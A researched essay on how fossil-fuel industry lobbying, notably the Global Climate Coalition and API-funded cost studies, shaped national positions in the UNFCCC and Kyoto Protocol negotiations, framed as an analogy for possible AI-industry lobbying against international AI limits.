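# Fossil-fuel industry lobbying and national positions in climate treaty negotiations, and what similar lobbying could mean for AI limits

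## How an industry can shape a country's position on a treaty

Coal, oil, power and manufacturing companies have lobbied to influence what their governments will accept in international negotiations on greenhouse gas emissions. Organised lobbying began in 1989 with the Global Climate Coalition (GCC), an American industry group that opposed binding emission limits. The lobbying mainly targeted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which set binding emission targets for developed countries only. It was most visible in the United States and Australia. AI developers and chipmakers now lobby governments as well. If states ever negotiate AI limits, meaning international restrictions on developing the most capable AI systems, those companies may be in roughly the same position as coal and oil companies were in the 1990s.

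A company cannot vote at a treaty conference or ratify a treaty, so any influence it has must come through a government. Knowing the steps a government takes between deciding what it wants and becoming legally bound helps explain how that influence works.

### The steps of a treaty

Before a negotiation, officials in the capital settle a national position, which sets out what the country's negotiators should seek, what they may accept and what they must refuse. Ministries often disagree about it. When the United States prepared for the Law of the Sea talks, for example, the Defense Department cared most about sea-lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. Once the position is settled, the negotiators bargain with other governments. Under the UNFCCC, they do this mainly at a yearly meeting, the Conference of the Parties (COP).

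Once negotiators agree on a text, the conference adopts it. Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind any state. A government signs to show that it intends to join, but the state is bound only when it ratifies the treaty, a separate step under its own domestic rules. States that never signed can also join later, which is why the United Nations treaty collection lists 83 signatories of the Kyoto Protocol and 192 parties. Participation means both joining and staying in, since a state that has ratified may still withdraw.

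The American procedure for ratifying treaties is unusually hard to get through. The Constitution lets the president make treaties only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate or not act. If the committee does not act, the treaty stays pending from one Congress to the next rather than returning to the president. If the committee reports it, senators can attach reservations by simple majority before the final vote on a "resolution of ratification", which 34 senators can block if all 100 vote. The president must still ratify the treaty after the Senate consents; an interview on the U.S. Senate website describes the Senate's action as necessary but not sufficient. American opponents of a treaty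 can therefore stop it at several stages, sometimes without a recorded defeat.

A treaty also needs enough ratifications to take effect at all, and Kyoto had a double threshold. The Protocol would enter into force on the ninetieth day after at least 55 parties to the UNFCCC had ratified it, provided that these included developed countries responsible for at least 55 percent of the developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. (The treaty's name for this group is Annex I, and it takes in Russia and other former communist economies.)

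The Kyoto Protocol's condition on the number of countries was easier to meet than its condition on emissions. *International Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (Dessai, Lacasta and Vincent, 2003) records that 105 countries had ratified by March 2003, but they accounted for only 43.9 percent of the relevant emissions. Because the United States had rejected the treaty, Russia, with 17.9 percent by the paper's figures, could decide whether the Protocol entered into force. It did so only on 16 February 2005, after Russia had ratified. The emissions condition gave a few large emitters something close to a veto, and it made the industries in those countries more worth listening to than they would have been under a rule that only counted countries.

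### Why the firms organise and the public mostly does not

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it, though people commonly assume it will. He wrote that unless the group is small, or something compels or separately rewards its members, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests".

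For example, a hypothetical rule would cost 50 firms $1 billion, or $20 million each, and bring 300 million people benefits worth $5 billion, or about $17 each. The country would gain $4 billion overall.

Now suppose a $10 million lobbying campaign is sure to defeat the rule. Any one of the firms would come out ahead by paying for the whole campaign itself. If the campaign cost $100 million, no firm would pay for it alone, but a levy of $2 million on each would still save every firm ten times what it paid. Even a campaign that only raised the chance of defeating the rule by ten percentage points would be worth an average of $2 million to each firm, and would cost each member of the public an average of $1.67 in lost benefits.

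A counter-campaign of $10 million would cost the public about three cents per person. But nobody has a reason to contribute, because three cents is too little to affect whether they get the $17. Collecting the money would also probably cost more than the amount collected. So only the firms have reason to pay for lobbying, although the rule is worth five times as much to the public as it costs the firms.

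In general, Olson argued, a member will pay for the whole effort alone if its share of the group's gain is larger than the effort's total cost. He called a group with at least one such member "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay for everything, but each can see whether the others are contributing. Such a group may or may not act, and to act it needs some coordination, typically through a trade association. The 300 million people form a "latent" group, in which no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone. Acting becomes harder as a group grows, because each member's share of the gain shrinks, any few members are less likely to gain enough to cover the cost between them, and organising becomes more expensive. Unequal stakes make action more likely. If one of the 50 firms bore a fifth of the cost, $200 million, it would pay for even the expensive campaign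 by itself.

Mid-20th-century American data are consistent with this argument. A congressional index of lobbies listed 1,247 organisations, 825 of which represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. These counts do not prove the argument, because business also has more money than most groups.

Olson's argument applies to small groups of firms that would each bear a large share of a policy's cost. He did not think business as a whole was especially powerful, because it is itself a latent group with thousands of members and conflicting interests, and he noted that it had failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. A coalition across many industries ought to be harder to hold together than a small group of firms, though its founders can recruit trade associations that have already been set up and paid for for other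 purposes. Olson also conceded that his theory was not much use for studying philanthropic groups, whose members pay out of conviction. Many environmental organisations seem to belong in that category, so his theory should not be read as predicting that industry will face no organised opposition.

### The two-level game

Olson's argument explains who will lobby. The usual account of how lobbying at home affects a treaty comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Putnam describes a national leader as sitting at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with legislators, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. Negotiators have to find terms that people at both tables will accept. Putnam calls the full range of agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set", and a deal is possible only where countries'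 win-sets overlap. He counts as ratification any approval at home that the deal needs in practice, including the cooperation of people who could wreck it afterwards, and not just a formal vote.

In another invented case, foreign governments will accept a country's emission target if it is a cut of at least 5 percent, and the country's legislature will ratify any cut up to 10 percent. Any target between 5 and 10 percent can therefore succeed. If an industry persuades enough legislators to lower the limit to 7 percent, the target has to be between 5 and 7 percent, and the country still joins, on easier terms. If the limit falls to 4 percent instead, no target is acceptable to both sides. Then the talks fail, the other countries go ahead without this one, or its negotiators accept 5 percent anyway and the legislature refuses to ratify. Putnam calls this last outcome "involuntary defection",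 meaning that the government breaks its promise because it cannot get the deal ratified, not because it has chosen to cheat.

Industry pressure can get a country a better deal or prevent a deal altogether, depending on how far it goes. Up to a point, a narrow range of terms acceptable at home strengthens the negotiator, who can credibly say that the legislature will never accept more. In the Panama Canal talks, for example, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. An industry that wants no treaty can keep pushing, but one that wants a mild treaty has to worry that too much pressure will prevent any agreement.

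It is hard to tell from outside how much lobbying has shaped a government's position. A government that would rather not cut emissions has an incentive to blame its senators or its coal miners, and foreign negotiators cannot easily check. Putnam found that the leaders who reached an economic deal at Bonn in 1978 were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. A government's claim that industry limited what it could agree to is therefore weak evidence that industry did so.

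The size of the win-set depends partly on what people lose if there is no agreement. Putnam expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have small win-sets even without lobbying, because they lose less when there is no deal. The size also depends on the ratification rules, and a two-thirds requirement shrinks the win-set. Where a deal's costs fall heavily on a few, Putnam expected those few to have special influence over ratification, which overlaps with Olson's account.

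A country's leader can also block a treaty. In 1919 perhaps four-fifths of the Senate would have approved the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted, but President Wilson refused them. An industry that persuades the president to oppose a treaty may therefore not need to win over the 34 senators required to block it.

### Content and participation

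The two outcomes in the emissions example are influence on a treaty's content and influence on participation. Influence on content changes what the treaty requires, such as the size of a target or the penalty for missing it. Influence on participation changes whether a state joins and stays. Evidence of influence on content would be a changed instruction to negotiators or a changed clause, while evidence of influence on participation would be a failed vote, a treaty that a president never submits, or a withdrawal.

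One country's refusal to join a treaty can give others more influence over its content, as the talks of 2001 showed. With the United States out, the Protocol could not realistically reach its 55 percent threshold without Japan, Russia, Canada and Australia, and those governments used this leverage to win concessions. They obtained generous credit for carbon that forests and farmland absorb. Russia asked for double its initial allowance and got it. Japan secured a delay in deciding whether the penalties for non-compliance would be legally binding, and the European Union gave up its demand for a cap on meeting targets through emissions trading and projects abroad.

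Dessai and colleagues cite a model estimate that the emissions cut expected from the Protocol fell from 755 million tonnes of carbon before the final rounds of bargaining to 130 million afterwards. The modellers attributed 520 million of the 625 million tonnes lost to the American withdrawal, which leaves about 105 million for everything else, including the concessions. On these numbers, the absence of one large state reduced the treaty's effect several times more than the weakening of the text did. The split depends on what one assumes the United States would have done as a member, and some of the concessions would not have happened had it stayed.

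### Four points of entry

An industry can influence this process at four points. The earliest is when officials gather information to draw up the national position. They need to know what a target would cost, and the companies that would have to meet it hold much of the relevant data and can afford to commission economic models. These companies usually produce a cost claim, a public statement of what a policy would do to output, jobs or prices. If officials accept the figure, it enters the negotiators' instructions before bargaining starts, and historians may find no visible dispute.

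Industry representatives can also join a country's delegation, advise it, or attend the conference as observers. Trade policy offers a formal precedent. After a 1974 law, the United States set up an elaborate system of private-sector committees to keep its trade negotiators in touch with the industries concerned. Putnam read this as a way of co-opting those industries by making them face the consequences of their own demands, so access alone does not show who influenced whom. A multinational company may have such access in more than one country at once, and in some mining negotiations the same firm privately advised both its home government and the host government.

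The legislature formally acts only after a treaty is negotiated, but negotiators consider its likely response from the start. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution on what it would not accept in a climate treaty. If a lobby can make rejection look likely, it may never need the legislature to vote a treaty down.

Public opinion influences all of these people indirectly, and its effect is slower and less predictable. Putnam observed that turning a negotiation into a public controversy often draws in groups who care little whether the negotiation fails, which narrows what a government can ratify. But a lobby does not have to win over the majority. Polls in April 2001 found that most Americans and most Australians wanted their countries to join the Kyoto Protocol, and neither government changed its position that year.

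## The Global Climate Coalition and the voluntary climate treaty, 1989–1996

The GCC began in June 1989 as a monthly meeting of 16 companies and trade associations inside the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a lobby for American industry. The year before, the NASA scientist James Hansen had told Congress that climate change was already visible, and governments had created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses the science for them. In *Advocating inaction*, the sociologist Robert Brulle (2022) reconstructed the coalition's history from NAM's archives, tax filings, congressional testimony, press reports and four interviews. He cites earlier research that found companies formed the GCC in response to Hansen's testimony, which they thought alarmist. The Montreal Protocol had also just forced chemical companies to cut substances that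 damage the ozone layer, and the founders wanted to prevent similar rules for carbon.

The GCC had 43 members within weeks and peaked at 79 in June 1991. Some members were established trade associations, such as the American Petroleum Institute and the Edison Electric Institute.

For two years the GCC was only an informal committee of NAM. But the UN conference planned for Rio de Janeiro in 1992 admitted only recognised non-profit organisations, so the GCC drafted bylaws in October 1991 and became a separate body. (An advocacy group's archive study, the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), puts its independence later, at 1992 in one passage and 1995 in another.)

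### Members and money

By Brulle's count, electric utilities averaged about 22 percent of the coalition's membership over its life. Coal, steel and railway companies made up about the same share, bringing the combined total to some 45 percent. Oil and gas averaged 15 percent, and chemicals and transport 12 percent each. Many of the utilities burned coal and the railways hauled it, so by number of members the GCC was more a coal lobby than an oil lobby.

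Member counts are a poor guide to who controlled the GCC, though. The American Petroleum Institute represented all the major oil companies in the GCC from the beginning. One of its executives, William O'Keefe, chaired the GCC's operating committee from 1994 and later ran the whole coalition. The Climate Investigations Center found that coal, oil and gas interests also dominated the board. Brulle concludes that the distribution of power inside the GCC remains unknown.

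The money is easier to trace, at least from 1994, when the GCC began filing its own tax returns. Its income came entirely from dues and rose from just over $400,000 in 1994 to a peak of $1.7 million in 1997. Its spending rose from about $550,000 to over $2 million in the same years, then fell back to about $550,000 in 2001. It spent $8.3 million over 1994–2001, or roughly $1 million a year.

GCC dues in 1994 ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 per company. A large utility would have saved almost nothing by dropping out and letting the others pay, which is probably part of why the free-riding Olson described caused the GCC so little trouble at first.

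These figures leave out most of what the members spent on climate policy. NAM paid the coalition's costs before 1994, and member companies paid their own staff to sit on its committees. The advertising campaign that the GCC and other trade associations organised through an allied group in 1997 cost $13 million, more than the GCC's entire recorded spending. According to the Climate Investigations Center, members of Congress also received $63 million in contributions on behalf of GCC members between 1989 and 1999, but companies of this size lobby on many subjects, and it is not known how much of the money was related to climate.

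### Methods and arguments

Brulle groups the GCC's work into four practices: monitoring and disputing climate science, commissioning studies of what emission cuts would cost, running public relations campaigns, and lobbying officials and legislators.

The science work took the largest share of the committees' budget. A budget line called the "IPCC tracker" received over $78,000 in 1996, about two and a half times the average for other lines. It paid for company scientists to attend IPCC meetings and for papers on the panel's findings. An internal GCC paper advised quoting the IPCC's long, peer-reviewed chapters rather than the short summaries, whose wording governments negotiate.

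In July 1989 a DuPont representative testified to Congress for the coalition that the evidence of harm was inconclusive and possibly exaggerated. He opposed the United States acting alone and wanted industry scientists to take part in any research. By September 1990 the coalition had settled on the three arguments it would use for the next decade: that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts, that such cuts would damage the economy, and that developing countries would have to act too.

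The three arguments were independent. An official who accepted the science could still object to the cost, and one who accepted both could still refuse to act before developing countries did. The demand on developing countries was also a condition that the other side in a negotiation was unlikely to meet. The GCC pressed this demand at Rio, and Brulle believes it did so to rule out a binding treaty. He infers this motive from the demand's likely effect, but a steel company worried about foreign competitors could have made the same demand in good faith.

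### A convention and a national plan without binding cuts

More than 150 states negotiated the UNFCCC between February 1991 and May 1992. The GCC lobbied for a voluntary approach based on new technology and put the cost of controlling emissions at up to 2.4 percent of national output. The day before the IPCC was due to present an updated assessment in 1992, the GCC held a press conference with Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer, two well-known critics of climate science, who said there was essentially no evidence of global warming. At Rio, the GCC handed out a video claiming that more carbon dioxide would raise crop yields and help feed the hungry.

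The convention contained no binding cuts, and the GCC urged the Senate to approve it. The Senate did so by voice vote on 7 October 1992. The coalition was evidently content for the United States to join a climate treaty as long as it required nothing costly.

It is hard to say how much of this outcome the GCC caused. Brulle attributes the missing targets to American demands. His evidence that industry influenced those demands is that they matched what the GCC asked for, and that the GCC claimed a "strong and effective presence" in its own reports to NAM. Drilled, a climate news outlet, goes further, reporting that high-emitting industries made sure world leaders committed only to voluntary pledges. It cites documents from the International Chamber of Commerce and recollections of Canadian ministers.

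But the treaty's text was weak partly because the negotiators themselves wanted nearly every country to join. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *A Summary Report on the Eleventh Session of the INC* (1995), they wanted a consensus that a broad majority could support, and avoided specific policies that might limit participation.

The convention required each country to prepare a plan for addressing global warming, and after Bill Clinton's election in November 1992 the GCC focused on the American plan. It hired the public relations firm of E. Bruce Harrison, who had earlier devised the chemical industry's attack on Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring*. Harrison liked to present environmental policy as a balance between the environment, energy and the economy, which drew attention to the cost of every proposal. The firm's job was to spread doubt about the science, win support for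 the coalition's position and find outside experts to endorse it. The GCC also submitted testimony to congressional committees four times in 1993.

Clinton's plan, published in October 1993, relied entirely on voluntary measures. The GCC told NAM that it had played a "pivotal role", and Harrison's firm made a similar claim in its promotional material. The GCC was reporting to its parent organisation and the firm was looking for clients, so both had reason to exaggerate. The administration may also have been reluctant to start another fight, since the Senate had dropped Clinton's proposed energy tax earlier that year.

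### Defeat at Berlin

During 1994 the Clinton administration concluded that voluntary measures would not be enough, and officials began preparing to support binding limits at the first COP, held in Berlin in the spring of 1995. The GCC sent 25 delegates to the meeting. Shortly beforehand, it circulated a report by the forecasting company AccuWeather that found no increase in severe weather. Climate scientists dismissed the report, pointing out that the government's National Climatic Data Center had found otherwise.

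In the Berlin Mandate, the governments at Berlin agreed to negotiate numerical emission limits with deadlines and to require no new commitments from developing countries. The GCC had opposed binding limits and demanded that developing countries act too. It lost on both points and regarded the result as a disaster.

The GCC responded by concentrating on Congress. In July 1995 Harrison's firm drew up a plan to influence key members by recruiting business leaders in their districts, getting coverage in local newspapers and finding an economist to argue the coalition's case in the press. The messages were scientific uncertainty, economic cost and the loss of American sovereignty. The change of target made sense because at Berlin the GCC had been one of many observers trying to sway more than a hundred governments, while only 34 senators were needed to keep the United States out of any treaty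 those governments agreed.

### The GCC's own scientists

In 1995 the coalition's science committee was also preparing a primer on climate change for publication. Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist and co-chair of the committee, wrote a draft. According to the Climate Investigations Center, he accepted in the draft that human activity was changing the climate and rejected each of the contrarian scientists' main theories as unconvincing, including the idea that changes in the sun explained the warming.

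The committee removed that section before publication. The version it approved called claims of a significant human impact "unsubstantiated". In the same month as Bernstein's draft, the GCC cited some of the scientists whose work he had rejected in its newsletter, and said there that no credible evidence linked human activity to climatic change. It was still emphasising natural variability in 1999.

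The draft came to light years later through litigation, and it is the best evidence that the coalition's public position differed from what its own experts thought. It does not show what every member company believed, since only the science committee is known to have handled it. But that committee included staff from Exxon, Texaco, the American Petroleum Institute and several large utilities, so the scientist at Mobil was not the only person who knew about the draft. The papers do not explain why the committee cut the section.

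### Madrid and the attack on Ben Santer

The IPCC was by then finishing its second assessment. In November 1995, 177 delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to agree the wording of the scientific summary. Scientists, environmental groups and industry representatives also attended. John Houghton, who co-chaired the meeting, recalled in *Madrid 1995* (2008) that the GCC was among the most active in challenging the IPCC's conclusions, and that its people worked closely with the delegates of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters.

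The hardest arguments concerned Chapter 8, which covered whether a human effect had already appeared in the climate record. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted the summary to call part of this evidence "preliminary" instead of "more convincing", the draft's wording, and delegates argued over the change for an hour and a half. They spent more than an hour on whether "the balance of evidence" suggested a human influence. They finally accepted that it suggested a "discernible" influence, after the British delegate proposed that word.

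Houghton thought the meeting had made no unsatisfactory compromises. Kevin Trenberth, one of the lead authors, gave a much gloomier account in *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary*, which he seems to have written very soon after the meeting. He recalled that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stayed away from the small groups meant to settle disputed wording and then offered amendment after amendment in the full session. In the last hours, with about 30 percent of the countries still in the room, he wrote, "all of the wording was that of the Saudies". He and Houghton agree about which countries obstructed the meeting but disagree about how much those countries gained. The sentence about a discernible human influence still survived, and it undercut the first of the GCC's three arguments.

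The GCC then attacked the chapter, which its lead author, the American climate scientist Ben Santer, had revised after Madrid. In a memorandum titled *The IPCC: Institutionalized "Scientific Cleansing"*, the Global Climate Coalition (1996) compared the October 1995 draft with the published version and accused the IPCC of breaking its own rules by deleting passages that cast doubt on the human effect on climate. Newspapers repeated the accusation. On 12 June 1996 the *Wall Street Journal* printed an article by Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, who said he had never seen a "more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process".

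Santer had changed the text at the request of governments. Before the Madrid meeting several of them, especially the United States, had pointed out that the opening summary of Chapter 8 did not quite match its conclusions. Others repeated the point in Madrid, and participants agreed to revisions. Houghton, IPCC chairman Bert Bolin and another co-chair wrote to the *Wall Street Journal* to explain that the authors had kept within the rules. The paper printed a much shortened version and kept running articles that repeated Seitz's accusation. The American Meteorological Society published an open letter supporting Santer.

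Most delegates saw no merit in the charges, according to Brulle, and an IPCC official he interviewed called the attack "totally ineffective". One likely reason is that many of the governments at the second COP, in Geneva in July 1996, had also been at Madrid and knew where the revisions had come from. *Wall Street Journal* readers did not know this, and the campaign against Santer continued for months in the United States.

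The GCC did not persuade its own government either, although it had excellent access. Before the Geneva meeting, the State Department asked for its views, and the GCC responded with a paper in which it questioned Santer's integrity and objected to the phrase "discernible human influence". It had 28 registered delegates in Geneva, and another 17 people from member companies attended under the names of eight other organisations. That July, the United States announced that it would seek binding limits. BP left the coalition in October.

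Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts (2023) recount in *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* that a paragraph in a draft decision said the IPCC's assessment should serve as a basis for urgent action. When the exasperated chair of the UNFCCC's scientific body asked for a show of hands, more than 100 countries supported the paragraph and 11, mostly oil exporters, opposed it. The governments dropped the paragraph. Brulle therefore overstates the outcome when he writes that the parties at Geneva "fully endorsed" the assessment.

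### Working through other countries' delegations

Eleven countries could defeat a hundred because the UNFCCC has no agreed voting rule. In the early 1990s Saudi Arabia and its allies in OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, refused to accept any form of majority voting, so governments take almost every substantive decision by consensus. In practice, Depledge and colleagues write, two or three countries may be enough to block a decision. An American lobbyist who could not persuade the US government could therefore get results by helping another government that already wanted to obstruct the negotiations.

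Don Pearlman was the person most associated with this approach. He had been an Interior Department official under President Reagan before becoming a partner in the Washington law firm Patton Boggs. He ran the Climate Council, a smaller and more secretive group than the GCC, with coal companies and other industries as members. He refused to name his clients. A 1995 profile in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* gave him a lasting nickname, the "high priest of the carbon club".

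The best evidence of Don Pearlman's role is a briefing that the US State Department wrote in 2001 to prepare its lead climate negotiator for a meeting with him. The briefing, quoted in Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Don Pearlman, Climate Council Meeting*, described him as an adviser to "Saudi and other participants" in the negotiations. The officials who wrote it regarded him as a friend of the administration and had no obvious reason to invent the connection.

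Contemporary reporting supports this. The Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Global Warming Summit* (1997) stated as fact that Pearlman had written proposed amendments for Kuwait's delegation. The head of Malaysia's delegation told the paper that he had seen fossil-fuel producers consult Pearlman before making a decision. He also described a closed meeting at which a Middle Eastern delegate asked to delay a vote while he went to the bathroom. The chair sent an escort, who found Pearlman waiting outside. An OPEC official said only that Pearlman often "exchanges views" with its representatives, and a man from the American Petroleum Institute complained of "ludicrous scapegoating".

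According to The Irish Times' *Vagueness is credo of High Priest of the Carbon Club*, *Der Spiegel* had already reported in 1995 that a Kuwaiti delegate submitted changes to a text in Pearlman's handwriting. This may be the same episode that the Los Angeles Times described, in which case the two reports should not count as separate evidence. Houghton gives a first-hand account of the GCC's work with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates at Madrid, and The Independent's *Global warming is here, experts agree* reported at the time that both countries relied heavily on briefings from two American lobbying organisations. It is therefore reasonably well established that American lobbyists advised oil exporters' delegations and sometimes drafted for them.

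The evidence for other claims about Pearlman is weaker because it comes from his adversaries. In *The Carbon War*, Jeremy Leggett (2000), a former Greenpeace campaigner and long-standing opponent, alleges that Pearlman had a role in the attack on Santer. Bolin also said that Pearlman and John Shlaes, the GCC's executive director, had initiated the attacks, but Bolin was defending his own organisation. The GCC's own memorandum, by contrast, clearly shows that the GCC took part.

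Observers also suspected that OPEC's blocking of the voting rule was Pearlman's idea. *Oil kingdom and a ‘high priest’ stall action for 30 years* (Chemnick, 2018) contains a competing account from Farhana Yamin, who was working with small island states. She recalled mentioning at a briefing that the islands' proposals would pass more easily if governments abandoned consensus. Saudi delegates in the audience took note and later insisted on consensus. Yamin thought they would have worked it out eventually anyway.

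Saudi Arabia had its own motive for obstructing the talks, so there is little reason to accept one campaigner's view, quoted by Chemnick, that the Saudis were Pearlman's "willing puppets". The country depends on oil exports, and officials from its energy ministry, which is close to the state oil company, have always dominated its delegation. It joined the UNFCCC at the last moment that would still let it take part at Berlin, and it used its seat to slow the talks. Pearlman could offer the delegation legal skill and an encyclopedic knowledge of the documents, but the obstruction continued after he died in 2005. A researcher who went through published accounts of the talks from 2012 to 2018 counted 45 acts of Saudi obstruction.

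## How the American petroleum industry's cost estimates were made, 1991–1998

The GCC's second argument, that cutting emissions would damage the economy, relied on estimates, many of the best-known of which came from the consulting firm Charles River Associates (CRA). The American Petroleum Institute (API) paid for a CRA study in 1991 and repeatedly hired the same economist, David Montgomery, for climate policy disputes until 1998. Montgomery had earlier worked at the Congressional Budget Office and the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency.

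The historian Benjamin Franta (2021), in *Weaponizing economics*, reconstructed this work from the published reports, press coverage, the Congressional Record and an interview with Paul Bernstein, one of Montgomery's co-authors. He concludes that the economists used models that inflated costs and ignored benefits. Franta has been a consulting expert in climate litigation and discloses that his findings may be relevant to it. The details of CRA's models remain proprietary, but enough of the reports are public to check much of his account.

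### From emissions to lost output

The clearest example is the study Charles River Associates produced for the American Petroleum Institute in January 1997, before the Kyoto conference. Montgomery adapted it as a chapter of *The Costs of Kyoto* (Montgomery, Fisher and Lal, 1997).

CRA used a general equilibrium model, a computer model of a whole economy in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. CRA's model covered 80 countries and regions and the trade between them. The economists ran it once without a climate policy and once with an emission limit, and reported the difference as the effect of the policy.

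In the run without a policy, emissions from the industrial countries of the OECD grew from 2.8 billion metric tons of carbon in 1990 to 4.7 billion in 2030. The limit from 2010 onwards was about 2.5 billion tons, 10 percent below the 1990 level. Meeting it required cutting emissions 30 percent below the forecast level in 2010 and 47 percent below it in 2030. Because the limit was fixed, every extra ton of forecast growth added a ton to the required cut. The forecast also explains much of the difference between countries. By 2030 the United States had to cut 52 percent and Germany only 36 percent, partly because the contraction of East German industry had already lowered Germany's emissions.

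The economists then calculated the energy price that would bring about the cut. Businesses in the model combined labour, capital and energy. The economists set elasticities of substitution, which describe how readily a business replaces one of these with another when their relative prices change. If energy is hard to replace, its price has to rise a long way before people use much less of it. The implied carbon price is the charge on fossil fuels that would raise the energy price enough to bring about the cut. According to Franta, CRA put it at $200 to $350 per ton of carbon in 2010 and $430 to $580 in 2030.

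Governments now usually quote prices per ton of carbon dioxide, which weighs 3.67 times as much as the carbon in it. A price of $200 per ton of carbon is therefore about $55 per ton of carbon dioxide, and $580 is about $158.

Higher energy prices then raised production costs, lowered household incomes and made OECD exports less competitive. CRA estimated that the policy would make the OECD's gross domestic product (GDP) 2.8 percent lower in 2030 than it would otherwise have been, with the US loss near that average. The OECD economy was expected to be much richer by then, even with the policy. At a growth rate of 2 percent a year, a 2.8 percent loss means reaching a given level of GDP about 17 months later.

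### What a cheaper source of clean energy would change

A simplified example shows how much such a result depends on the price of clean energy. Suppose people use about 5 percent less energy when its price rises by 10 percent, which is a price elasticity of 0.5. If a 30 percent cut has to come entirely from using less energy, the price must rise to 2.04 times its original level, since 2.04 to the power of −0.5 is 0.7.

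If a clean source is available without limit at 1.3 times the fossil price, nobody has to pay more than that, so the price rise stops at 30 percent. People use about 12 percent less energy, and the clean source replaces enough fossil fuel to make up the other 18 percentage points of the cut.

Economists call such a source a backstop technology. CRA's economists included one, but according to Franta they assumed it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much if clean energy turned out cheaper than expected. In the example, a backstop at four times the fossil price makes no difference until the required cut reaches 50 percent, and one at six times the price makes none until 59 percent. In CRA's results, the backstop became competitive in 2015 in France, Italy and Japan, where energy was already expensive and only a very large carbon tax would have reduced energy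 use enough.

The carbon price is also a poor measure of a policy's cost. If the country in the example originally spends $100 billion a year on energy, the cut costs it about $12.9 billion without the clean source and $7 billion with it. These figures include the extra expense of clean energy and the value of the energy uses people give up, and assume that the government returns the tax revenue to the public. The clean source reduces the price rise by more than two-thirds but the cost by less than half. Gaskins and Weyant (1993), summarising a model comparison by Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum, treated projected carbon taxes as a rough guide to how much market intervention a target would require. API and its members often quoted the price per ton as though it were the cost.

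### The other assumptions

CRA's economists assumed that the economy was already performing as well as it could, so any emission limit had to reduce output, and their model could only estimate by how much. Some energy researchers disputed this assumption at the time. In *Saving Money and Reducing the Risk of Climate Change*, Geller (1991) calculated that more efficient cars had saved American consumers over $20 billion, so the carbon emissions they avoided had a net cost of about minus $200 per metric ton, compared with CRA's figure of plus $200 that year.

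Montgomery (1992), in *The Cost of Controlling CO2 Emissions*, objected to this kind of study because engineers could not explain why consumers passed up efficiency measures that supposedly paid for themselves. The objection is reasonable, because a buyer who turns down an efficient car may dislike something about it that the engineers did not count. But people also miss savings for reasons that a policy could fix. For example, a landlord has little reason to choose an efficient boiler when the tenant pays the fuel bill. Montgomery found the economic models more convincing than the engineering ones, but he conceded that nobody had reconciled the two.

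For a deadline as close as 2010, there was a decent argument for assuming that countries would cut emissions mainly by using less energy, though Franta calls this assumption "illogical." In *Economic Impacts of Carbon Taxes* (1994), a study for the electric utilities' research institute (EPRI), Montgomery, Yanchar and Hughes pointed out that power plants, vehicles and buildings last for decades and that their owners can rarely switch fuels in the meantime. They estimated that even with a tax of $200 per ton, fuel switching would provide only about 20 percent of the reductions. The argument is much weaker for 2030, because owners would have replaced a lot of this equipment by then anyway.

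In 1992 Montgomery argued that acting quickly could be "sheer waste" because better technology would make emissions cuts much cheaper later. Yet in the 1997 study, the clean-energy backstop still cost at least four times as much as fossil fuel in 2030. If he was right about technology in 1992, the later cost estimates were too high.

The 1997 study also left out any benefit from limiting climate change, so its 2.8 percent figure counted only costs. The 1991 study did include a small benefit, which it put at zero until the end of the 21st century and about 0.5 percent of national output after that. Franta says Montgomery offered little evidence for this estimate.

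### How the claims hardened

Montgomery's summary of the 1991 study was fairly careful. He wrote that holding emissions at or below current levels "could require" a tax of $200 or more per ton of carbon, and that this would reduce gross national product (GNP) by 1.7 percent in 2020 and 2.4 percent in 2100. He acknowledged limits to what anyone knew about the costs. But he also applied the 1.7 percent to the existing economy, which came to $95 billion. *Carbon Tax Concerns* (Crow 1991) had already reported the cost in the trade press as "$95 billion in 1991".

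In a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, William O'Keefe, then API's executive vice president, wrote that the tax could mean a 2 percent drop in GNP "in the last half of the 1990's". Montgomery had projected that loss for 2020, more than 20 years later. O'Keefe described CRA as an economics research organisation and did not mention that API had paid for the study.

The next dispute was over President Clinton's 1993 proposal to tax fuels largely by their heat content, measured in British thermal units (BTU). API hired Montgomery through another consulting firm, DRI/McGraw-Hill. He estimated that the BTU tax would reduce GDP by $73 billion and eliminate nearly 400,000 jobs by 1998. At the press conference, someone asked whether this was an independent study that would stand up to peer review or one made to meet the client's expectations. Montgomery answered that it was "certainly the first."

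He did add that a tax used to reduce the deficit takes purchasing power out of the economy, and that monetary policy would have to offset this. Franta complains that Montgomery and API left such offsets out when they quoted the high figures to the public. In the 1994 study for the utilities, a $100 carbon tax lowered GDP in 2010 by 2.3 percent, but by only 1.6 percent if monetary policy kept unemployment from rising.

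API and other industry groups used the DRI study to launch the American Energy Alliance, which spent millions of dollars threatening the re-election of Democratic senators in swing states. The tax failed in the Senate. Franta attributes this to the alliance's strategy, but fear of losing their seats may have been enough to change senators' minds without the study.

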